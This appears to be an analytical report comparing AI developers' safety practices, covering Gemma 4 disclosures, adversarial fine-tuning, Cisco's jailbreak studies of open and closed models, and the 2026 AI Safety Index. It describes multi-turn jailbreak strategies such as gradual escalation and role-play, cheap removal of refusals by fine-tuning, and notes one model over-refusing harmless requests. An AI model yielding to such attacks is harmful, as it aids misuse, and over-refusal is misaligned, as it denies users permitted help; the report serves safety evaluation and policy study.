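California's SB-53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives companies' promises some force for the first time, but it also favors vague promises, because a company that makes few precise commitments has less to violate. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments expose companies to liability and argues that this is the purpose of frameworks.

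Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They propose that developers keep the limits of an existing general framework but leave a wider margin below them, depending on who might misuse the model, where people might run it and how well society could cope.

### What Google reports for Gemma 4

Google is the most useful comparison for Meta and OpenAI because it offers both a leading closed model, Gemini, and a popular open one, Gemma. In *Inside the Gemmaverse*, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in August that Gemma models had passed a billion downloads. Many of those downloads were repeated or automatic, so the number of users is much smaller.

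Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) commits the company to identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without extra mitigations, detecting when a model reaches them, and preparing mitigations in advance. The question is how much of this the public can see Google applying to Gemma.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, states that Gemma 4 underwent "the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". It describes only content evaluations, in which automated tests and human testers looked for material on child sexual abuse, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit text, hate speech and harassment. Google ran them all without safety filters, which is the right condition for a model that people will run on their own machines. Google reports "minimal policy violations" at every model size and large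 improvements over Gemma 3, but gives no rates.

On the six practices, Gemma 4 is covered by a company framework and has a public model card. The card reports the effect of training against harmful content only in general terms. Its safety section has no scores for biological weapons or hacking, names only internal teams and does not describe adversarial fine-tuning. The comparison with Gemini may well mean that Google ran dangerous-capability tests on Gemma 4, but if so, a developer choosing a model would have to take the result on trust.

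Some of the missing evidence comes from Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, in which Gemma 4 31B beat Meta's own model on most of the biology and chemistry tests. In Google's benchmarks, Gemma 4 31B answered 84.3 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 42.4 per cent for the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, running without its reasoning mode. The questions are harmless, but the score doubled within one generation, so safety tests on Gemma 3 reveal little about what Gemma 4 could do.

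Google DeepMind says it removed child sexual abuse material from the training data at multiple stages, removed some personal information, and filtered other text for quality and safety. It does not mention removing material on hazardous biology. Google also publishes a pretrained version of each model, without refusal training, as Meta did with Llama 2.

In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google says it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage". With open weights, this monitoring can involve little more than counting downloads, reading about public projects and looking at modified versions that people post online.

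Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rest on a few open base models, a flaw in one model spreads to all the products built on it. Gemma is one such model. Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that Google's medical models, now built on Gemma 4, can retrieve patient records and calculate clinical scores, and that people have made more than 1,000 specialised versions of the MedGemma family. Since even harmless further training can weaken refusals, Google's safety results for Gemma 4 may not hold for those versions. Google tells developers to validate them clinically, which should catch bad medical answers but may not show whether a model has become easier to misuse.

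### Adversarial fine-tuning since gpt-oss

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is still the only well-documented case of a Western developer training its own open model to be as dangerous as possible before releasing it. A year later, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* still used it as the example of the practice. Mistral has not described a similar test for Large 4, Google does not describe one in its safety section on Gemma 4, and accounts of Muse Spark Open do not mention one.

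*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study by the security company Cisco, says that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all noted steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely. Such steps are much weaker than testing what happens when someone does fine-tune a model maliciously, and the survey by Casper and colleagues found such tests only at OpenAI.

The two surveys also differ on Alibaba. Chang and colleagues counted it, with DeepSeek and Mistral, among developers whose technical reports did not acknowledge safety or security, while Casper and colleagues found that it had written at least a little about choosing training data for safety. They may have read different documents or applied different standards. A single reader's finding that a developer "does not mention" a practice deserves some caution.

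Cost does not explain why so few developers have followed OpenAI. Replicating its full study, which assumed an attacker with a million dollars to spend, would be too expensive for a university project such as Apertus, but NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft could afford it many times over. A developer could also remove a model's refusals for a few dollars and rerun its ordinary capability tests on the modified model. With web search added, this cheaper version would have produced most of OpenAI's biology findings.

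### Eight open models under the same attacks

Documents are a poor guide to how a model behaves, so tests that run the same attacks on several developers' models are useful. Chang and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, one from each developer, in two ways. In one test, they sent each model 1,024 hostile prompts, each as a separate conversation, drawn at random from Cisco's private collection. In the other, an automated attacker held conversations of roughly five to ten turns, adjusting its approach to the model's replies. It pursued 96 harmful aims with five strategies, such as working toward the aim gradually or asking the model to play a character.

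| Model | Developer | Parameters | Success, single prompt | Success, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 1 billion | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21 billion | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu, now Z.AI | 106 billion | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 14 billion | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 32 billion | 12.7% | 86.2% |
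| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 123 billion | 22.0% | 92.8% |

On average, 13 per cent of single prompts and 64 per cent of conversational attacks succeeded. Cisco describes conversational attacks as two to ten times as effective as single prompts, but in its own figures the ratio ranges from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4. The choice of strategy mattered much less than the choice of model. Success rates for any one model varied by at most 15 percentage points across the five strategies, while the gap between the most and least resistant models was at least 56 points for each strategy.

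Mistral's model did worst in both parts, in line with the other tests of its refusals. It was also one of the oldest, dating from July 2024, and Mistral stated in its model card that it "does not have any moderation mechanisms". Meta's result is more surprising, because Meta had published far more safety work than Mistral, but Llama 3.3 was only six points better in conversation. This is partly because Cisco tested the models without a guard model such as Llama Guard, which Meta expects companies to add.

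Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to the developers' priorities. In their view, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba concentrate on capability and leave protection to whoever deploys the model, while Google and OpenAI build more protection into their models. This explanation is plausible for OpenAI, but the study did not test it. The researchers compared the developers' documents with the scores, and because they had only one model per developer, they could not separate a company's priorities from a model's age, size or design.

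#### The trouble with Gemma's score

Model size is the most serious of these complications. Google scored best in the conversation tests, but Cisco tested a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters, from a family that went up to 27 billion. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation or write an answer too poor to count as harmful, and the test would count both as resistance. The single-prompt results support this explanation, since Gemma complied more than twice as often as gpt-oss or Phi-4.

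The three smallest models were all among the four most resistant to conversational attacks, but size cannot be the whole explanation. GLM-4.5-Air is larger than Llama 3.3 and failed far less often. In Cisco's 2026 test, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model resisted conversational attacks better than the smaller one. Chang and colleagues left a comparison of sizes within one family for future work. Until someone tests Gemma 3 27B or Gemma 4 31B in the same way, Google's low score should not count as evidence that it trains open models more safely than Meta does.

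#### How far to trust the figures

When Cisco tested gpt-oss-20b again in 2026, conversational attacks succeeded 79.6 per cent of the time, twice the rate in the table, and single-prompt attacks 14.2 per cent, up from 6.4. The weights had not changed, so the difference must come from the attacks, the scoring or the way Cisco ran the model. Rankings within one test are therefore safer to use than the rates themselves, and rates from different years should not be compared.

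The number of conversations is also unclear. Chang and colleagues give a total of 499 across all models, which would be about 62 each. With that few, a measured rate of 50 per cent could easily be off by 12 points in either direction, enough to reverse the order of GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-4. But 96 aims with five strategies each would need 480 conversations per model, so 499 may be the number for each model, which would reduce the uncertainty to about four or five points.

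GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, conducted the attacks and judged whether they succeeded. A stronger attacker would probably have found more weaknesses. An old model may also have judged evasive answers to be harmful or missed harmful ones, and Cisco warns that the results may include both kinds of error. Cisco used its own commercial testing product and recommends buying the kind of protection it sells.

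None of this changes the largest gaps. Roughly nine in ten conversational attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, and no plausible error would bring them level with gpt-oss-20b in the same test. Country of origin is a poor predictor of attack success here, with rates ranging from 26 to 87 per cent for the American models and from 48 to 86 per cent for the Chinese ones.

### Closed models under the same kind of pressure

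The follow-up, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested only closed models, 15 in all from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, with 2,006 single prompts and about 97 conversations for each. Conversational attacks succeeded between 7.9 and 88.3 per cent of the time. SiliconANGLE (2026) compared the upper figure with the 92.8 per cent for Mistral Large 2 in the earlier study.

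| Closed model | Success, single prompt | Success, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

Some closed models resisted better than any of the eight open models in the first study, but Gemini 3 Pro did worse than four of them. Keeping the weights private does not by itself make a model resistant to persuasion. The two studies used different prompts and models from different years, so they support only a rough comparison.

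Cisco notes that results on its public leaderboard of model security may reflect a provider's own protections as well as the model's resistance, so filters on a company's servers could have improved a closed model's score. The leaderboard now covers more models than either study, and Cisco updates it continually.

Widely used safety benchmarks, including AILuminate, send one prompt and score one answer. Conley and Chang conclude that results on such tests do not reliably predict how a model will hold up in conversation, which applies to Mistral's and Google's reports as much as to Anthropic's. In the open-weight study, Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b had identical single-prompt rates but were 15 points apart in conversation. Conley and Chang also cite research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a better score may show only that the model has become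 more capable.

Settings can matter as much as training. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its conversational failure rate by 45 points. The provider of a closed model can fix such a setting for everyone, but users of open-weight models can choose it themselves. Users can turn Gemma 4's reasoning mode on or off, but Google's summary of its safety tests does not give separate results for each setting.

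These tests cover many kinds of harmful request, from misinformation to malicious code. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) focuses on the most dangerous ones, using widely available techniques to try to get round safeguards against requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Resistance varied substantially between providers and between the two areas, and several leading models fell short of the minimum standard its researchers propose. Developers have put more effort into safeguards in these areas than in any others, so the researchers expect models that fail in them to be vulnerable elsewhere too.

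## Geography or the open-weight business model as the explanation

Mistral has adopted fewer of the leading laboratories' safety practices than OpenAI, Google or Meta. Unlike them, it is based in Paris and makes most of its money from models whose weights it publishes. Either difference could explain its record, and each explanation can be tested against the behaviour of other companies.

### What each explanation predicts

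Geography could influence a developer through local law, professional networks and political climate. Law can penalize developers for skipping a practice. Researchers who move between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take methods and expectations with them, and a company outside that network may not face the same pressure from its own staff. Political climate could matter because a government that wants a domestic rival to the American companies has little reason to ask that rival to slow down.

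The EU has gone further than most governments in regulating AI, so Mistral should be among the more careful developers if law is the main influence, and among the less careful if networks and political climate matter more. In both cases, if geography is the explanation, companies in the same place should behave alike whether or not they release their weights.

The business-model explanation starts with customers who pay for control. Mistral AI tells prospective clients in finance, defence and government that their critical work requires "deep control, ownership, and production reliability". Such clients consider a model refusal they cannot switch off a defect. Developers also cannot see how people use downloaded copies, so they receive few reports of misuse that would justify hiring a team to deal with it.

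Responsibility then passes to whoever deploys the model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued for this division in 2023, when EU lawmakers were considering rules for the underlying models. In a statement that the software developer Willison reproduced on his blog, Mensch compared a language model to the programming language C. He wrote that governments ban malware but do not regulate C, even though people can write malware in it.

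Open release also lowers the return on some safeguards. The European think tank CFG points out in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that thousands of models stripped of their safeguards already circulate. A company may reasonably question spending heavily on refusal training that others will undo.

| Test case | If geography decides | If the business model decides |
|---|---|---|
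| An American start-up that lives on open models | Resembles OpenAI and Anthropic | Resembles Mistral |
| Two Chinese companies, one with a closed flagship and one with an open flagship | Much alike | The company with the closed flagship does better |
| An American company that sells only access to its flagship | Does well | Does well |
| An American company that publishes weights as a sideline | Does well | Does well, because the closed product pays for testers |

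Only the top two rows can separate the explanations. The others can still show that both are incomplete.

### The 2026 safety index

The widest comparison across regions is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, news reports, public benchmarks and a survey sent to the companies.

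Seven outside researchers and governance specialists then graded the companies from F (0) to A+ (4.3) against a fixed standard. Each reviewer graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Home | Flagship | Weights | Answered survey | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
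| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 | Closed | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | London, American-owned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | Closed | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5 | Open | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4 series | Closed | No | 0.65 |
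| DeepSeek | China | V4 | Open | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Large 3 | Open | No | 0.33 |

Even Anthropic earned only a C+. Mistral, in its first appearance, received an F in five domains and a D- for information sharing.

The reviewers relied mainly on public evidence, so a company that tests in private and publishes nothing scores much like one that does not test. Mistral could have filled some gaps through the survey, but Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the company never answered the institute's many messages (eNCA, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*).

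The four companies that did not answer the survey took the bottom four places, averaging 0.58 against 1.83 for the five that did. That gap is larger than the one between American and Chinese companies. Not answering probably lowered their scores somewhat, because the answers served as evidence and answering was itself an indicator. But a company with little to report also has less reason to reply. Mistral also lacks a public framework, which no survey answer could have supplied.

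Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe. A company could decline to sign the statement and still test its models well.

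This matters little to Mistral's ranking. If reviewers weighted all indicators in a domain equally, the survey and the statement together would count for one thirtieth of the total score. Top marks on both would add about 0.14 to Mistral's score, enough to match DeepSeek but not to approach Meta. Existential safety, the domain closest to the institute's campaigning, barely affects the lower rankings because six of the nine companies failed it.

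Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. With open weights, it said, "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the safety controls they need. The objection holds for one indicator, which measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning. No developer can guarantee this once the weights are public. But with equal weighting, that indicator is worth at most 0.08 points, and another indicator favours open models because customers can run them privately.

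Mistral lost most of its marks for omissions unrelated to publishing weights. The institute found no safety framework, no dangerous-capability evaluations or outside testing of Large 3 before release, and no programme that pays people to report weaknesses. Mistral argued that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is a risk. That is a serious argument about who should set the limits on a model's use, but a developer should still find out what its model can do.

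The evidence also predates Shieldstral, Mistral Large 4 and Meta's open Muse releases, so the scores reflect Mistral's practice before its most careful release and Meta's while its flagship model was closed.

### Why the scores alone cannot decide

The gap in average scores between American and Chinese companies is almost the same as the gap between companies with closed and open flagships. The five American-owned companies average 1.78, the three Chinese companies 0.74, and Mistral scores 0.33. Companies with closed flagships average 1.63, and those with open ones 0.56. The two groupings overlap because the American companies all kept the weights of their graded flagships private, as the institute's evidence on fine-tuning confirms, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral published theirs. (The institute's privacy evidence lists Meta's frontier weights as available, which was true of Llama 4 but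 not of Muse Spark in June.)

| Average score | Closed flagship | Open flagship |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.78 (five companies) | None |
| China | 0.87 (Alibaba) | 0.68 (Z.ai and DeepSeek) |
| Europe | None | 0.33 (Mistral) |

The two empty cells are the ones that would settle the question. Without them, any estimate has to borrow from China. Suppose a company's score is the sum of three terms:

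score = *b* + *p* + *w*

Here *b* is the average for an American company with a closed flagship, *p* is the adjustment for being somewhere else, and *w* is the adjustment for publishing the flagship's weights. China is the only place with both open and closed flagships, and the difference there gives *w* = 0.68 − 0.87, or about −0.2. Mistral is 1.45 points below the American average. If open weights account for 0.2 of that, being in Europe accounts for the remaining 1.25 or so, almost nine tenths of the gap.

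This estimate depends too heavily on individual companies to be reliable. If Z.ai were the only Chinese company with an open flagship, *w* would be +0.01, and open weights would explain none of the deficit. If DeepSeek were the only one, *w* would be −0.40, and open weights would explain more than a quarter of it. The European adjustment also comes entirely from Mistral, so it includes anything peculiar to that company, such as its founders' opinions or its lack of response to the survey.

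The Future of Life Institute concludes from the failing grades of one American, one Chinese and one European company that poor safety is a global problem. These failures show that no region guarantees good practice, but not that regions are alike, since four of the five American companies passed and the only European one failed. American companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a wider spread than the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

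The geographical pattern is clearer in the domain grades. In risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing, all five American-owned companies received at least a D-, and the other four received an F. Alibaba was one of those four even though its flagship model is closed, so open weights cannot be the whole reason for the failures. Google DeepMind did well despite being based in London, which suggests that American ownership, or membership of the same professional circle, matters more than being located in the United States.

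### What the individual cases add

#### American companies that publish weights

OpenAI and Google are poor tests of the two explanations. They are American and their income does not depend on open models, so both explanations predict that they will have good safety practices. OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss does show that a developer can publish weights and still run demanding tests. Google has published much less about dangerous capabilities in Gemma 4, although it is also American and sells a leading closed model, so something besides geography and business model must explain that difference.

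Arcee AI and Reflection AI are better tests because they are American and open models are their main product. If geography were the explanation, they should resemble OpenAI, but neither appeared on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks. In that respect they resemble Mistral, as the business-model explanation predicts. This is the most direct evidence for that explanation among Western companies, but it is only moderately strong because the list covers one of the six practices, and both companies are much smaller than Mistral and never signed the Seoul commitments.

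NVIDIA, which gives models away and sells chips, did publish a safety framework, though late. Evidently, a company whose income comes from elsewhere can release many open models and still adopt at least the documentation practices. NVIDIA's size and its promise in Seoul could also explain why it published the framework.

#### Mistral's closed models

Mistral has also sold models without releasing their weights, but it published no safety framework that would have covered them, and Stanford's researchers found no disclosures about the training data of one of them, Medium 3. If releasing weights had limited Mistral's safety reporting, these closed models should have come with fuller reporting, because Mistral controlled the servers and could have monitored use.

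Mistral's closed models are therefore fairly strong evidence that the cause lies with the company as a whole rather than with the decision to publish a particular model. They don't show whether geography or the business model is responsible, because Mistral developed its closed and open models in the same place and sold both to customers who wanted control. Either explanation predicts that Mistral would treat them similarly.

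#### Meta before and after Muse

Meta changed its release policy while its location stayed the same. It published little safety evidence with the open-weight Llama 4, a great deal with the closed Muse Spark, and apparently much less with Muse Spark Open. It rose in the index from sixth place in the winter edition to fourth in summer 2026, although one of those two places came from xAI's fall.

A developer's fixed location cannot explain a change over time, but a change in local law can, and California's reporting duties began in January 2026. The institute's reviewers also linked Meta's 2025 leadership reshuffle to its more serious attitude toward extreme risks. The thinner reporting in October is therefore more informative, because the leaders and laws had not changed.

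Meta, however, earns its money from advertising and never depended on selling Llama. Its case therefore supports the part of the business-model explanation about losing control of models after release, but provides no evidence about customers who pay for customisation.

#### xAI

xAI received an F, although both explanations predict that it would do well, since it is American and keeps its flagship model closed. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting the thresholds in its framework to release decisions. They also criticised its Grok model's mass generation of sexual images, including images of children.

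This single case refutes any claim that American location and closed weights are enough to produce good practice, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that American closed-weight developers do better on average. xAI has also published more on severe risks than Mistral had by June, including a framework and some results on biological and cyber capabilities for Grok 4.1. Companies with low overall scores can still differ in the practices they have adopted.

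#### Chinese companies with open flagships

Z.ai and DeepSeek both scored above Mistral. DeepSeek's lead is only 0.14, less than half the distance between a D- and a D, so the order of DeepSeek and Mistral means little. Benchmark results in the same index are better evidence because they measure the models themselves and do not depend on the survey.

AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses, using 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. HarmBench measures resistance to attempts to get around refusals. The index used Stanford's results for both benchmarks and had none for Meta.

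| Model | Developer's flagship | AIR-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | Closed | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | Open | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Mistral did worst on both, and by a wide margin on AIR-Bench, where Z.ai did best. Age may explain part of the difference, since Mistral's model dates from December 2025 and the comparison includes newer ones. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 also probably refuses many harmless requests, since it scored 0.46 on XSTest, which checks that a model balances caution with helpfulness, while Mistral's model scored 0.94.

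The index also reports averages on Stanford's wider HELM Safety suite, which includes HarmBench and XSTest, but these support the ranking less well than the AIR-Bench and HarmBench results do. Mistral averaged 0.67, against 0.80 for DeepSeek and 0.81 for Z.ai. Much of this gap comes from a question set on social bias, which requires the exact expected answer and on which Mistral scored 0.14. Gemini scored zero on it, and its published average evidently leaves that result out. If the set were left out for the other developers too, Mistral would average about 0.8, slightly above Z.ai's 0.77 and below DeepSeek's 0.89.

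The three companies' refusal results differed, which suggests that open release does not by itself lead to weak refusals. Chinese law is a plausible reason for the difference. National rules require providers of public AI services to assess security before launch and set requirements on refusals, and a technical standard describes how to carry out the assessment. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance with the binding rules.

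China has no binding national rules on severe risks from advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, and all three Chinese companies failed the risk-assessment domain. They seem to have done most where the law required it and little elsewhere. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to the regulatory environment. This is the best evidence for geography as the explanation, though it supports only the influence of law, and it covers refusals better than any other practice. The difference in refusals also weakens the claim that customers for open models will not accept refusals.

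### Company size

Small companies have fewer people to run tests, and the top three places in the index went to very well-funded developers. Size is a good explanation for missing practices that need a large staff, such as trials with human volunteers, but the institute found that no company, including the richest, had run such a trial for the flagship model it graded.

Size is a much less convincing explanation for Mistral's missing framework, because the start-up Magic published one and the far larger Alibaba did not. Size complicates the comparison with Arcee AI and Reflection AI more, since their lack of frameworks could reflect a shortage of staff. A well-funded American company whose business depended on open models would be a fairer test, but the evidence contains no clear example.

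### Distance behind the frontier

A company whose models trail the best ones has some reason to test lightly, because its releases add less marginal risk. Open models have usually trailed; in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that they were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites that estimate and reports that DeepSeek has since narrowed the gap, while Llama 4 fell short of expectations.

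The 2024 range describes a previous generation of models, and the lag can now be short on some tests. By August 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 had almost matched the virology troubleshooting score that Meta reported for the closed Muse Spark in April, a lag of about four months. The gap with the best closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was probably larger. The gap also varies by task, so it can't be given as a single number of months.

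Distance from the frontier is a reasonable explanation for why Mistral tested its early models lightly. The best counterexample is gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested thoroughly even though it had stronger closed models. The explanation is also harder to defend for Large 4, which Mistral promotes as a leading open model for reproducing and patching software flaws.

Distance from the frontier also doesn't easily explain why Mistral Large 3 refused so few of the AIR-Bench requests. Refusal training takes comparatively little effort, and smaller models than Large 3 have received it. Weaker models may score lower because they misunderstand some harmful requests, but this alone is unlikely to explain why Mistral scored less than half as high as Z.ai.

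### What the leaders believe

Mensch has said that warnings about extreme AI risks are often "distraction tactics". According to the index's evidence, he has also called talk of human-level AI an attempt to create God and said that claims about language models helping to make biological weapons have little scientific support. A chief executive with these opinions would be unlikely to fund testing of whether the company's models could help make such weapons, one of the clearest gaps in Mistral's record.

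Leaders' public statements are evidently a poor guide to what their companies will do, although their private beliefs may be a better one. Elon Musk is the strongest example. He told a court in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", yet his company xAI received a failing grade. Mark Zuckerberg called deception by AI one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" in 2024, yet Meta published a framework the following February.

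Mensch's opinions also fit his company's commercial position. He argues that large rivals exaggerate extreme risks to obtain rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He has said of military customers that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", and he spoke about regulation in similar terms in 2023. He may have chosen an open-weight business because he already held these views, or he may hold them more firmly because his business depends on them. Meta gave more attention to severe risks after its leadership changed, which suggests that leaders matter, but it moved to a closed flagship at about the same time.

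### Legal exposure

Companies may be publishing what regulators can punish them for leaving out. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. California can fine developers for breaking their frameworks, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. The difference between Chinese companies' refusals and their risk assessments fits this explanation well.

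Legal exposure does not easily explain the timing of published safety frameworks. METR had counted twelve by March 2025, months before California's law took effect and more than a year before the European Commission could enforce its own rules. Most of those companies were acting on voluntary promises, and Mistral had made the same promise in Seoul. Mistral is also directly subject to EU law, so if legal exposure alone explained safety practice, we would expect it to do more than many of its rivals.

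The law may better predict what Mistral does next. Mistral released Large 4, its first flagship with reported outside testing, less than three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Fear of enforcement could have prompted the testing, but so could the model's greater hacking ability or customers' interest in security. A published framework with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons would be stronger evidence of the law's influence, because Mistral's customers have shown little sign of asking for one.
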